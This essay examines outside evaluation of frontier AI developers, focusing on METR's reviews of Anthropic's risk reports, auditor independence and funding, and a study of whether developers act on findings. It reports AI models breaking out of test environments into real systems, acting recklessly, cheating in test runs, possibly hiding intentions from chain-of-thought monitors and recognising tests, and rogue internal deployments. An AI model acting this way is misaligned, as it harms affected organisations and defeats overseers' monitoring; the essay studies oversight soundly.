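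METR prepared a private report for each participant before that approval. A company could apparently have read METR's findings about itself, disliked them and withdrawn without the public ever knowing it had taken part. Nothing suggests that a fifth company did this, but the published report would not show it if one had. METR's general conclusion, based on the companies that stayed, was that AI agents inside them could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust.

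METR had a reasonable motive for offering the option. Nobody had run such an exercise before, and some companies might have refused to join if leaving would embarrass them. METR could have made a smaller concession by publishing the list of participants at the start and letting any of them leave openly, without giving a reason.

Relationships with the companies also influenced smaller decisions. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It needed a fairly strong reason to contest a redaction. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

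Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but if unflattering claims have to meet a higher standard than flattering ones, a report can favour the companies even though everything in it is true. A customer choosing a model, or a regulator deciding where to look first, would also most want comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but thinks future assessments need clearer standards on what companies must disclose.

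### The case against METR, and the replies

The argument in SE Gyges's essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* does not depend on anyone at METR being dishonest. Gyges praises METR's professionalism and candour, and takes much of the evidence from METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated, and that the managers who control an auditor's career should not have such ties either.

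Gyges also links METR's funding to investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off, and more recently METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where this money would end up but admits having no proof.

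The essay also contrasts METR's roughly 35 employees with Anthropic's thousands. METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they make themselves unwelcome.

These points are more persuasive together than separately. An auditor who has either friends at a company or an insecure position may still be able to write a harsh report, but METR's evaluators may have both. METR's account of its own pilot describes a high bar for contesting redactions, which is the kind of mild self-restraint one would expect in that situation.

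There are several replies to Gyges, though most come from people who were not responding to Gyges. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that AI companies and safety officials defend evaluators by saying that the field has few experts and nearly all of them know each other. They also argue that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to the job. The auditor who did not know that peanuts could carry salmonella had no such ties to the industry's experts, and that independence did not improve the audit.

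But the field's small size does not excuse every tie between assessors and developers. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That addresses the concern about timing, but the appointment shows how quickly a new conflict can arise for future work.

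METR's funding is more diverse than the chain through Coefficient suggests. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably survive the loss of any one $10 million grant. Donors who give because they fear an AI catastrophe may prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones. Some critics dislike evaluators' links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which such fears are common. METR could therefore face pressure in both directions, and the pressures would not necessarily cancel out.

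METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic would not have chosen, such as its finding that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research. An organisation that Anthropic controlled is unlikely to have published that finding, though METR could still have been more lenient elsewhere.

Another reply is that METR never offered to be a regulator. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it called its work on GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots and said it mainly aimed to develop the science of evaluations, for use by governments, companies or other assessors. Much of Gyges's anger is at Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, and METR's modest account of its role makes that comparison look worse. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that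 Anthropic repeated the comparison in October.

The assessor's independence would matter less if the evidence about risk were public. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people are too quick to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. Cotra's reasons are that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is at an early stage, and that companies do not yet make standard claims that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, since opaque judgements give nobody a basis for developing standards.

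An assessor's friendships matter much less if readers can check the reasoning. When evidence has to stay private, it would help for METR to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, as Gyges proposes. METR could afford this, and the review would replace guesses about individual relationships with an outside judgement, though it would not resolve the objection about authority.

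### Other ways to choose and pay

Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. After the 2008 crisis, Congress considered having a public body assign rating agencies to securities but ordered a study instead. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation of AI.

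| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Developers or donors, voluntarily | The fund's managers | Access, and whether to keep contributing |
| Levy | Developers, by law | Whoever the law names | Access, unless the law requires it |
| Assignment by a regulator | The developer or a common fund | The regulator | The fee, unless the regulator fixes it |
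| Government evaluators | Taxpayers | The government | Access, unless the law requires it |
| Insurer | The developer, through premiums | The insurer | Which insurer to use, or whether to buy cover at all |

A pooled fund is the easiest option to start because it needs no legislation. It also looks affordable. If Anthropic's expected $200 million a year went into a common fund, it could pay for about 40 audits at $5 million each, a price within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for their most demanding levels. But every developer would prefer its competitors to pay, and a large contributor that disliked a report could threaten to leave. The fund would also need managers whom the contributors did not appoint.

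A compulsory levy stops developers from threatening to take their business to another assessor. The body that oversees auditors of American listed companies already gets most of its money from compulsory fees on those companies. Developers would still lobby over the size of the levy and what it could pay for. In the United States, drug companies' fees cover much of the cost of reviewing new medicines, and the regulator negotiates the terms with the industry every five years. Smaller developers may also object to paying for assessments that mostly concern the largest ones, unless the levy rises with revenue or computing power.

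Having a regulator assign the assessor is the option closest to the Gujarat system, and the most direct way to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. This is difficult because only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model, whereas 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the Gujarat experiment. If a regulator were choosing at random from three candidates, and one lacked biologists and another was already working for a competitor, it would have little real choice. The regulator would also have to know enough to judge which assessors were competent, and developers would have to give access to assessors whose security they had not approved.

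Government evaluators do not need developers as customers, and they can work with classified material. However, they have to compete with AI companies for staff, usually while offering much lower pay. Though independent of companies, they may depend on ministers, who may want a domestic developer to succeed or to use its models for defence. Managers at the Federal Aviation Administration overruled their own experts on the 737 MAX even though they did not need Boeing's fees.

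An insurer is the only assessor on the list with its own money at stake. In the nineteenth century, American insurers of steam boilers began to inspect the boilers they covered, because an explosion would cost them more than an inspection. But AI insurers have few past losses to estimate risk from, and no policy would cover the full cost of a catastrophe. An insurer whose liability is capped at $500 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records, than to the dangers covered in a frontier developer's risk report.

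Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. They have the expertise, but Curi reports that some observers consider such reviews unlikely because competition is fierce. The arrangement would also give each company a reason to be lenient with a rival that would soon review it, or to be harsh if that could slow the rival down.

Any of these designs could include the repeat visits that may have produced much of the improvement in Gujarat. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests with the same model, time and access, without the first team knowing which ones. This would work best for tests of what a model can do, where two competent teams should get similar results. There is no measurement to check a judgement that risk is "low" against, but two teams could still reach their conclusions separately and publish where they disagreed. The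 developer would have to give more outsiders access to its most sensitive systems, and it would no longer know in advance which findings a second team would check.

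## Has outside review made AI developers' own assessments better or worse?

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed with the company's main conclusion about risk every time, though often for different reasons, and it found errors that Anthropic then began correcting. METR published its objections along with its conclusions, so readers can follow what happened to many of the objections. Anthropic's claims and METR's access varied between reviews.

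| Review | Anthropic's claim | What METR saw |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with staff |
| March 2026 | The same for Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
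| May 2026 | The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field was very low | The report, an internal review, the questions from a staff survey, and some results of internal monitoring |
| October 2026 | The risk from misalignment was low | Only Anthropic's internal version of its August report |
| November 2026 | The risk from automated research was low | A private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data |

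### A question about training

Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions in writing, including that training had not penalised the models for revealing bad intentions in their chains of thought. Such penalties could teach a model to stop writing down its intentions without giving them up, and monitors that read its reasoning would then miss them.

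Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is the clearest example in the five reviews of an outsider improving what the developer knew about its own models. METR had no document or test result that contradicted Anthropic, but the company could not properly answer METR's question without looking again.

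METR also wanted to check the written answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers, but this is weak evidence that the answers were accurate, because one employee knows only part of how a model was trained.

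METR's main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad motive might not be a complex task. A model could learn during training to act on the motive without spelling it out, and could learn to recognise tests in the same way. METR still considered this unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

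An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, and the published version listed 12, three of them significant. These counts are a crude measure of improvement, because METR added some new issues between versions and a company can resolve an issue by making its claim more precise without making anything safer.

METR judged that Anthropic's redactions struck a reasonable balance and confirmed that the public version marked every redaction. It recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted information about how its models differed in capability, and Anthropic added a summary. Readers still couldn't check the underlying estimates, and METR, which had seen them, couldn't directly verify them either.

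### Six days of revisions

The second review followed a similar but faster process. METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February 2026 and received a revised report on 3 March. After comparing the two versions of the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

One significant issue was that Anthropic had not said clearly enough what capabilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. The other was that the company's argument focused on misalignment arising from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. METR pointed out that other stages of training could also cause misalignment.

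In six days, a company can clarify an argument or add a result it already has, but it can rarely run a new set of experiments. Answering METR's two main objections would have required new experiments, and both objections still applied after the revision.

METR's first concern was that Anthropic's tests for misalignment might not be sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 could probably recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. In its own capability tests, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although it had not checked the two models in identical ways. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR marked its agreement with this claim as "uncertain".

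The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and the next review focused on that survey.

Developers and reviewers settled some disputes in private. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, and METR initially had a significant objection to how Anthropic presented this evidence. METR reduced the objection to a minor one after Anthropic told it that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had found nothing more worrying in a basic check of those tasks. Anthropic also disclosed that a published test of covert sabotage had methodological problems, so Opus 4.6 probably performed worse on it than the company had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but more inclined to expect undetected mistakes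 in Anthropic's other experiments.

Readers learned of both problems from METR's review, so the review improved what the public knew even where it did not improve Anthropic's own report. But a reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed both problems.

METR accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it first assessed the risk.

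### The missing survey answer

The third review, in May 2026, examined Anthropic's claim about automated research. An AI system that can do human researchers' work could speed up the development of dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests that Anthropic used to measure this ability, so the tests could no longer rule out that it had the ability. Anthropic instead relied mainly on the staff survey.

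The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven of the 16 employees said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then messaged those five directly and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

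One of the five had never said so. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had no direct answer to the question and had counted the missing answer as a no. METR classed this as a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people thought the model had less than a 50% chance of meeting the threshold, some only after a follow-up, and that one person had not answered.

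METR had missed this error in March. In its review of the sabotage report, METR complained that Anthropic's wording overstated the survey results, but also stated that all five people had changed their answers. It learned that this was wrong only after Anthropic gave it more detail about the follow-up. A reviewer can notice from a summary alone that it is too confident, but usually needs the underlying records to find out that it is wrong.

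The missing answer made little difference to the estimate of risk. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the survey had more serious weaknesses. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which would not support a claim of very low risk. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

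The survey's design may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Its introduction said that the results would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one table asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. If any of the 11 who answered "unlikely" had also misread the question, nobody would have asked them about it, so the follow-up could only lower the estimated risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people it followed up with, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

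METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up research long before it replaced every researcher, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

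In an unusual kind of substitution, outside evidence made up for Anthropic's inadequate evidence, so the company's conclusion stood without the company having to support it. METR said that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have treated some of the problems as critical. Using all the evidence was the right way to judge whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous. But the agreement on "very low" makes it easy to overlook that Anthropic's own assessment was inadequate, which is the useful finding for anyone asking whether the company can assess its own models.

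METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and to describe the software improvements as "modest". These corrections would make the report more accurate but would not make the survey more informative. METR published a second version of its review that assumed Anthropic would make them. In that version, it had no remaining complaints about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it kept all its significant objections to the reasoning.

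### Agreement for different reasons

Jurkovic and colleagues had less to work with in October 2026. Like Anthropic, they judged the risk from misalignment to be low, but this was a best guess, based mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Anthropic also cited limits on its models' abilities, but its argument about pervasive unseen misalignment relied almost entirely on such misalignment being very unlikely.

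The difference between these reasons will matter more as models improve. If the risk is low because a company's training methods reliably produce well-behaved models, the same methods may keep it low for the next model, whereas limited capability stops being a reason for reassurance once a more capable model arrives. METR and Anthropic could therefore agree about the August models and still disagree sharply about their successors.

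Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, so their agreement is weak evidence that the risk was low.

Anthropic removed nothing from the outside review, but it left some examples out of the public version of its own report. The omitted examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In March, by contrast, METR had found that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions.

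The November review had much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more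 informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to 2. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any such figure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own range for the pace of capabilities progress was about 1.3 to 3 times the pace before October 2025. When estimates are this uncertain, a developer that reports only which side of a threshold it is on leaves out most of what it knows.

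METR could correct this impression because it had read both versions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its companion assessment of how fast AI was accelerating research. Readers could learn that METR disagreed with Anthropic's emphasis, but they had much less evidence for deciding who was right.

News coverage simplified the finding further. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Brinsa describes a narrower conclusion, that most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. The headline number leaves out both the disagreement among METR's staff and the limit to well-specified tasks.

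### The fourth incident

While these reviews were under way, Anthropic discovered the cybersecurity incidents described earlier, in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. A competitor's disclosure prompted the search. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later.

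According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have accessed the internet and identified three incidents within about a day. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests, told the organisations it could reach, and published its findings on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

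In August, Anthropic started collecting transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents. While doing this, staff noticed a set of transcripts that the first search had missed, in which the models had also had internet access. They searched these and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic says it had used AI agents to choose the transcripts for the first search because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

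The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four again is encouraging, but a search that caught only 80% of such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The four may also have been easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

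The discovery shows that preparing evidence for someone else can expose gaps in a company's own search. It does not show that outsiders search better than insiders, because METR had not yet examined the missed transcripts. Anthropic might have found them anyway, but it had already published its first account and had no obvious plan to repeat the search.

The fourth incident also matters for the earlier reviews because it happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which METR began to review the following month. In March, METR was reassured by weeks of public use without major incidents, but neither it nor Anthropic knew that a version of the model had already broken into real systems. The evidence from public use was still relevant, because the incident occurred in a test without the usual safeguards. But the discovery weakens any argument that relies on the absence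 of known incidents. METR had warned of this weakness in October 2025, when it recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers. A reviewer who reads a written argument is unlikely to find an incident that the company doesn't know about.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, disregarding evidence that the systems were real. It said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed.

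Anthropic reached the new explanation through its own experiments, before METR had reported. The company may have worked more thoroughly because it knew METR would examine the same transcripts, or it may have had more time. In the meantime, the first explanation had spread. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress the misconfiguration best explained the incidents, and later walked this back. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

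### The test environment that wasn't sealed

The same incidents also show what can go wrong when a developer relies on an outside organisation. Irregular, one of Anthropic's evaluation partners, had built the test environments, which had an unintended internet connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew about the connection until July, about six months after the first known incident.

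Either organisation could have found the problem, but the checks they carried out were not enough. Anthropic lists three checks that both could have done and that would have made the incidents less likely: testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, monitoring the tests as they ran, and reading more of the transcripts or network logs afterwards.

This fits the worry that two organisations sharing a task will each leave part of it to the other. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic did less because Irregular was involved. Establishing that would require comparing how carefully Anthropic checked Irregular's environments and its own, and Anthropic has not published such a comparison. Irregular was also supplying a test, and nobody appears to have treated its involvement as a verdict that the models were safe. Anthropic accepted an assumption about how the test worked without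 checking it enough.

Keeping the tests in-house would not necessarily have been safer. Anthropic's own staff might have made a similar mistake, and the company uses outside partners partly because they can build a wider variety of scenarios than it could alone. A sealed environment can also fail, as when OpenAI's models escaped theirs by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. In a separate test with no misunderstanding about the connection, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave one of Anthropic's models internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

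Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Partners must now meet its requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. This should reduce the confusion over who checks what, but it makes Anthropic responsible for checking the organisations that help check its models.

### What review changed, and what else was changing

The five reviews and the fourth incident are reasonable evidence that outside scrutiny corrected particular errors. METR's questions led Anthropic to revise its account of training pressure and exposed the missing survey answer. The March revisions made the company's argument clearer. Collecting transcripts for METR led to the discovery of the fourth incident and to a far larger search.

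Most of these changes improved what Anthropic knew or wrote about its models. There is less evidence that the reviews changed how the company trained or controlled them. After METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic avoid putting unnecessary pressure on its models' reasoning, the company suggested steps toward this for future models. But thezvi's account of the August 2026 report lists exposing the chain of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot" among the problems Anthropic disclosed. The 2025 review may have made Anthropic more likely to look for and admit this problem, but it did not prevent it.

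Anthropic also seems to have kept reviewing its own reports rather than simply handing that work to METR. In each of the first three reviews, METR received an internal review of the same report. When Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, they released the internal review alongside METR's. But staff could put less effort into an assessment even if internal review continues, and a published review does not show how many hours or tests went into the assessment.

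We also don't know what Anthropic would have done without METR. During the same 13 months, its models became much more capable, new laws came into force, and several companies disclosed serious incidents. Any of these could have led Anthropic to assess its models more carefully. The first three hacking incidents were discovered because of OpenAI's disclosure, and no outside reviewer helped find them.

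We also cannot measure improvement by comparing METR's reviews over time, because they covered different dangers and models, and METR had far more access in November than in October. A later review with fewer objections could mean that Anthropic's work had improved or that METR had seen less of it. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion all five times, so only its objections can distinguish good assessments from poor ones.

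### Evidence from other developers

There is less evidence from developers other than Anthropic. METR (2025) reported in November that it had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release and assessed its risks. Earlier, for GPT-5, it had given OpenAI a list of assumptions to confirm, much like the one it later gave Anthropic. In both cases METR assessed the model directly and did not compare successive drafts of OpenAI's own risk assessment, so these projects provide little evidence of whether that assessment improved.

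The early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI has a similar limitation. METR produced its own assessment of the risk from AI agents inside the companies and reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers could therefore place more trust in the findings, but they could not see whether any of the four companies had changed how much it tested its own agents.

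OpenAI's work on gpt-oss comes closer, because outsiders reviewed the company's methods and it changed its experiments in response to their comments. This is another example of a review improving the work it covered, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI did less work elsewhere.

The developers that take part may also be unrepresentative. A company that expects to do well, or has a strong internal safety team, has less to fear from inviting METR in. In the effort model described earlier, careful companies are the most likely to reduce their own effort when an outsider also looks for flaws. Companies that refuse outside review could therefore differ from participants both in how careful they are and in how they would respond to review.

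In 2025, METR planned to assess each participating company periodically, as well as individual models. Repeated assessments of the same companies would be more useful than one-off reviews for studying whether outside review replaces a company's own risk assessment, provided METR kept its methods and access consistent enough to compare the results.

### Data that would reveal substitution

Nobody has published a measurement of whether developers did less of their own assessment work after outsiders became involved. Companies could start to measure this with records they probably already have, such as the staff time, computing power and number of tests devoted to each kind of danger. If a company put less effort into assessing biological risks after hiring outside biologists, while its effort in areas without outside reviewers stayed the same, that would suggest outside review had replaced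 some of its own work. The company could also have moved staff for good reasons, so researchers would need to know what else had changed.

Records of a developer's effort would not show a decline in attention. In the circuit-board experiment described earlier, people who followed a robot inspector worked as long as people working alone but found fewer defects. Measuring the problems the developer catches would be better.

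One method is to have the developer and an outsider search separately for flaws, and to record their findings before either sees the other's list. Let D be the number of flaws the developer finds, O the number the outsider finds, and B the number both find. If the searches are independent,

developer's catch rate ≈ B ÷ O

total number of flaws ≈ D × O ÷ B

Suppose that in the first year the developer finds 24 flaws and the outsider finds 15, with 12 on both lists. The developer found 12 of the outsider's 15, which suggests that it catches about 80% of all flaws. That puts the total at about 30, of which both missed about three. A year later, the outsider again finds 15, but the developer finds only 12, with six on both lists. The estimated total is still about 30, but the developer's catch rate has fallen to about 40% and both have missed about nine. The outsider found 15 flaws in both years,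 so a reader who saw only that count would not notice the developer's decline.

The two searches will rarely be fully independent. If the developer and the outsider tend to miss the same flaws, the method will make the developer look better than it is and underestimate how many flaws remain. Some flaws are also much more serious than others. Estimates based on only a dozen or so flaws would be rough, so researchers would need results from several companies or several years.

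A company could avoid some of these problems by planting flaws itself. It could leave a harmless but unauthorised connection in some of its test environments, tell a randomly chosen half of its teams that an outside partner would also inspect their environments, and count how many connections each half found. If the informed teams found fewer, the likely cause would be that they expected an outside check. The company would have to keep the planted connections away from real systems and remove them afterwards.

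Developers could also randomly choose which parts of a risk report outsiders would review, and tell staff which parts those were before they started work. Independent experts could later grade every part without knowing which ones had been chosen. If the chosen parts were worse, staff had probably relied on the reviewers. If they were better, the developer would still need to check that staff had not neglected the other parts to work on them.

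The public internal and external reviews from Anthropic's 2025 pilot provide some of the data needed to compare insiders' and outsiders' findings. But METR read a draft of the internal review while working on the external one, so the overlap between them can't show what each reviewer would have found alone.

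## Do developers act on what outsiders find?

Anthropic corrected several errors after METR pointed them out, but one company's response to one reviewer is a narrow basis for judging the industry. The broadest evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published with the Belfer Center, a Harvard policy centre, in November 2026. They collected outsiders' findings about frontier models and looked for public evidence that the developers had responded. They found no adequate response to 86% of the findings they classed as significant risks.

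### How the researchers counted

Casper and colleagues started with 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the findings in stages.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings in the reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
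| Those that also met criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with an adequate public response | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 |

The first filter removed 909 findings. It kept only empirical, unfavourable findings about hazards recognised in developers' own public safety frameworks, so it would exclude a favourable test result or a general observation about frontier models. Using the developers' frameworks makes it hard for a company to reply that a hazard is not its responsibility.

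The frameworks are a rough guide, though. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in high-risk industries, and the median score was 18%. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell easily what the company had promised to do about a particular danger. Casper and colleagues set their criteria for significant risk in advance, which at least kept them from adjusting these after seeing which findings companies had ignored.

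An adequate response had to be a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. This standard is strict. Suppose an institute reports that a certain way of phrasing requests gets a model to explain a dangerous laboratory procedure.

- The developer writes in its next system card, the report it publishes with a new model, that it retrained a filter because of the institute's finding. This counts if the retraining is proportionate.
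- The developer retrains the filter but writes only that it has "strengthened biological safeguards". This does not count, because the company has not linked the change to the finding.
- The developer thanks the institute and promises to study the report. This does not count either, because nothing has changed.

A developer might also publish a good argument that the finding is wrong. Evaluators make mistakes, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Such a test may not show how a model behaves when it works for hours with software tools. A reasoned rejection is a proper answer to a weak finding, but it is not a mitigation, so it would apparently be counted among the 154.

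### Responses that nobody outside can see

The 86% figure measures missing public responses, and the share of risks that companies left unfixed could be much lower. If developers fixed 65 (about 42%) of the 154 findings that got no public response, they would have fixed half of the 179 significant findings. That is possible, because companies have reasons not to announce fixes. Crediting an outsider means admitting that the company's own tests missed something, and describing the fix may help attackers.

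Some safeguards have clearly improved. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get around the later model's safeguards as the earlier model's. UK AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested. Developers may have improved some safeguards in response to outside findings without saying so, or they may have made the improvements anyway.

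In other cases the developer may never have heard about the problem directly. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, explain that many researchers do not report the flaws they find, partly because they lack legal protection and an established way to report them. Others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Overlooking an academic paper is a different failing from reading a private warning and doing nothing.

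Timing also affects the count, because a developer had at most about three months to respond to a finding from August 2026 before the study appeared. The reports averaged about 2.5 findings each, so several findings may concern the same model or the same underlying flaw, and 86% can't be read as the share of companies that ignore outsiders.

Other errors could make the figure too generous to developers. The companies themselves documented the 25 adequate responses, and a new safeguard may not work. The sample also contains only published findings. OpenAI's 2025 contracts required assessors to get its approval before publishing, so some adverse findings may never have entered the count. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether negative findings "were softened or withheld". Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that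 one developer with at least nine outside testers let evaluators publish after a company review and possible redaction, and wrote its own summary of their key findings.

Casper also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for much stronger outside scrutiny, so the Belfer Center study supports a position that at least one of its authors already held. Still, it is hard to dispute the narrow conclusion that what a developer publishes usually doesn't show whether it dealt with a significant outside finding.

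Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those 40 involved binding action.

### Weaknesses that developers fixed

Developers have sometimes acted quickly. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have combined them to take over the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. UK AISI had also sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and some of the reports led to engineering changes.

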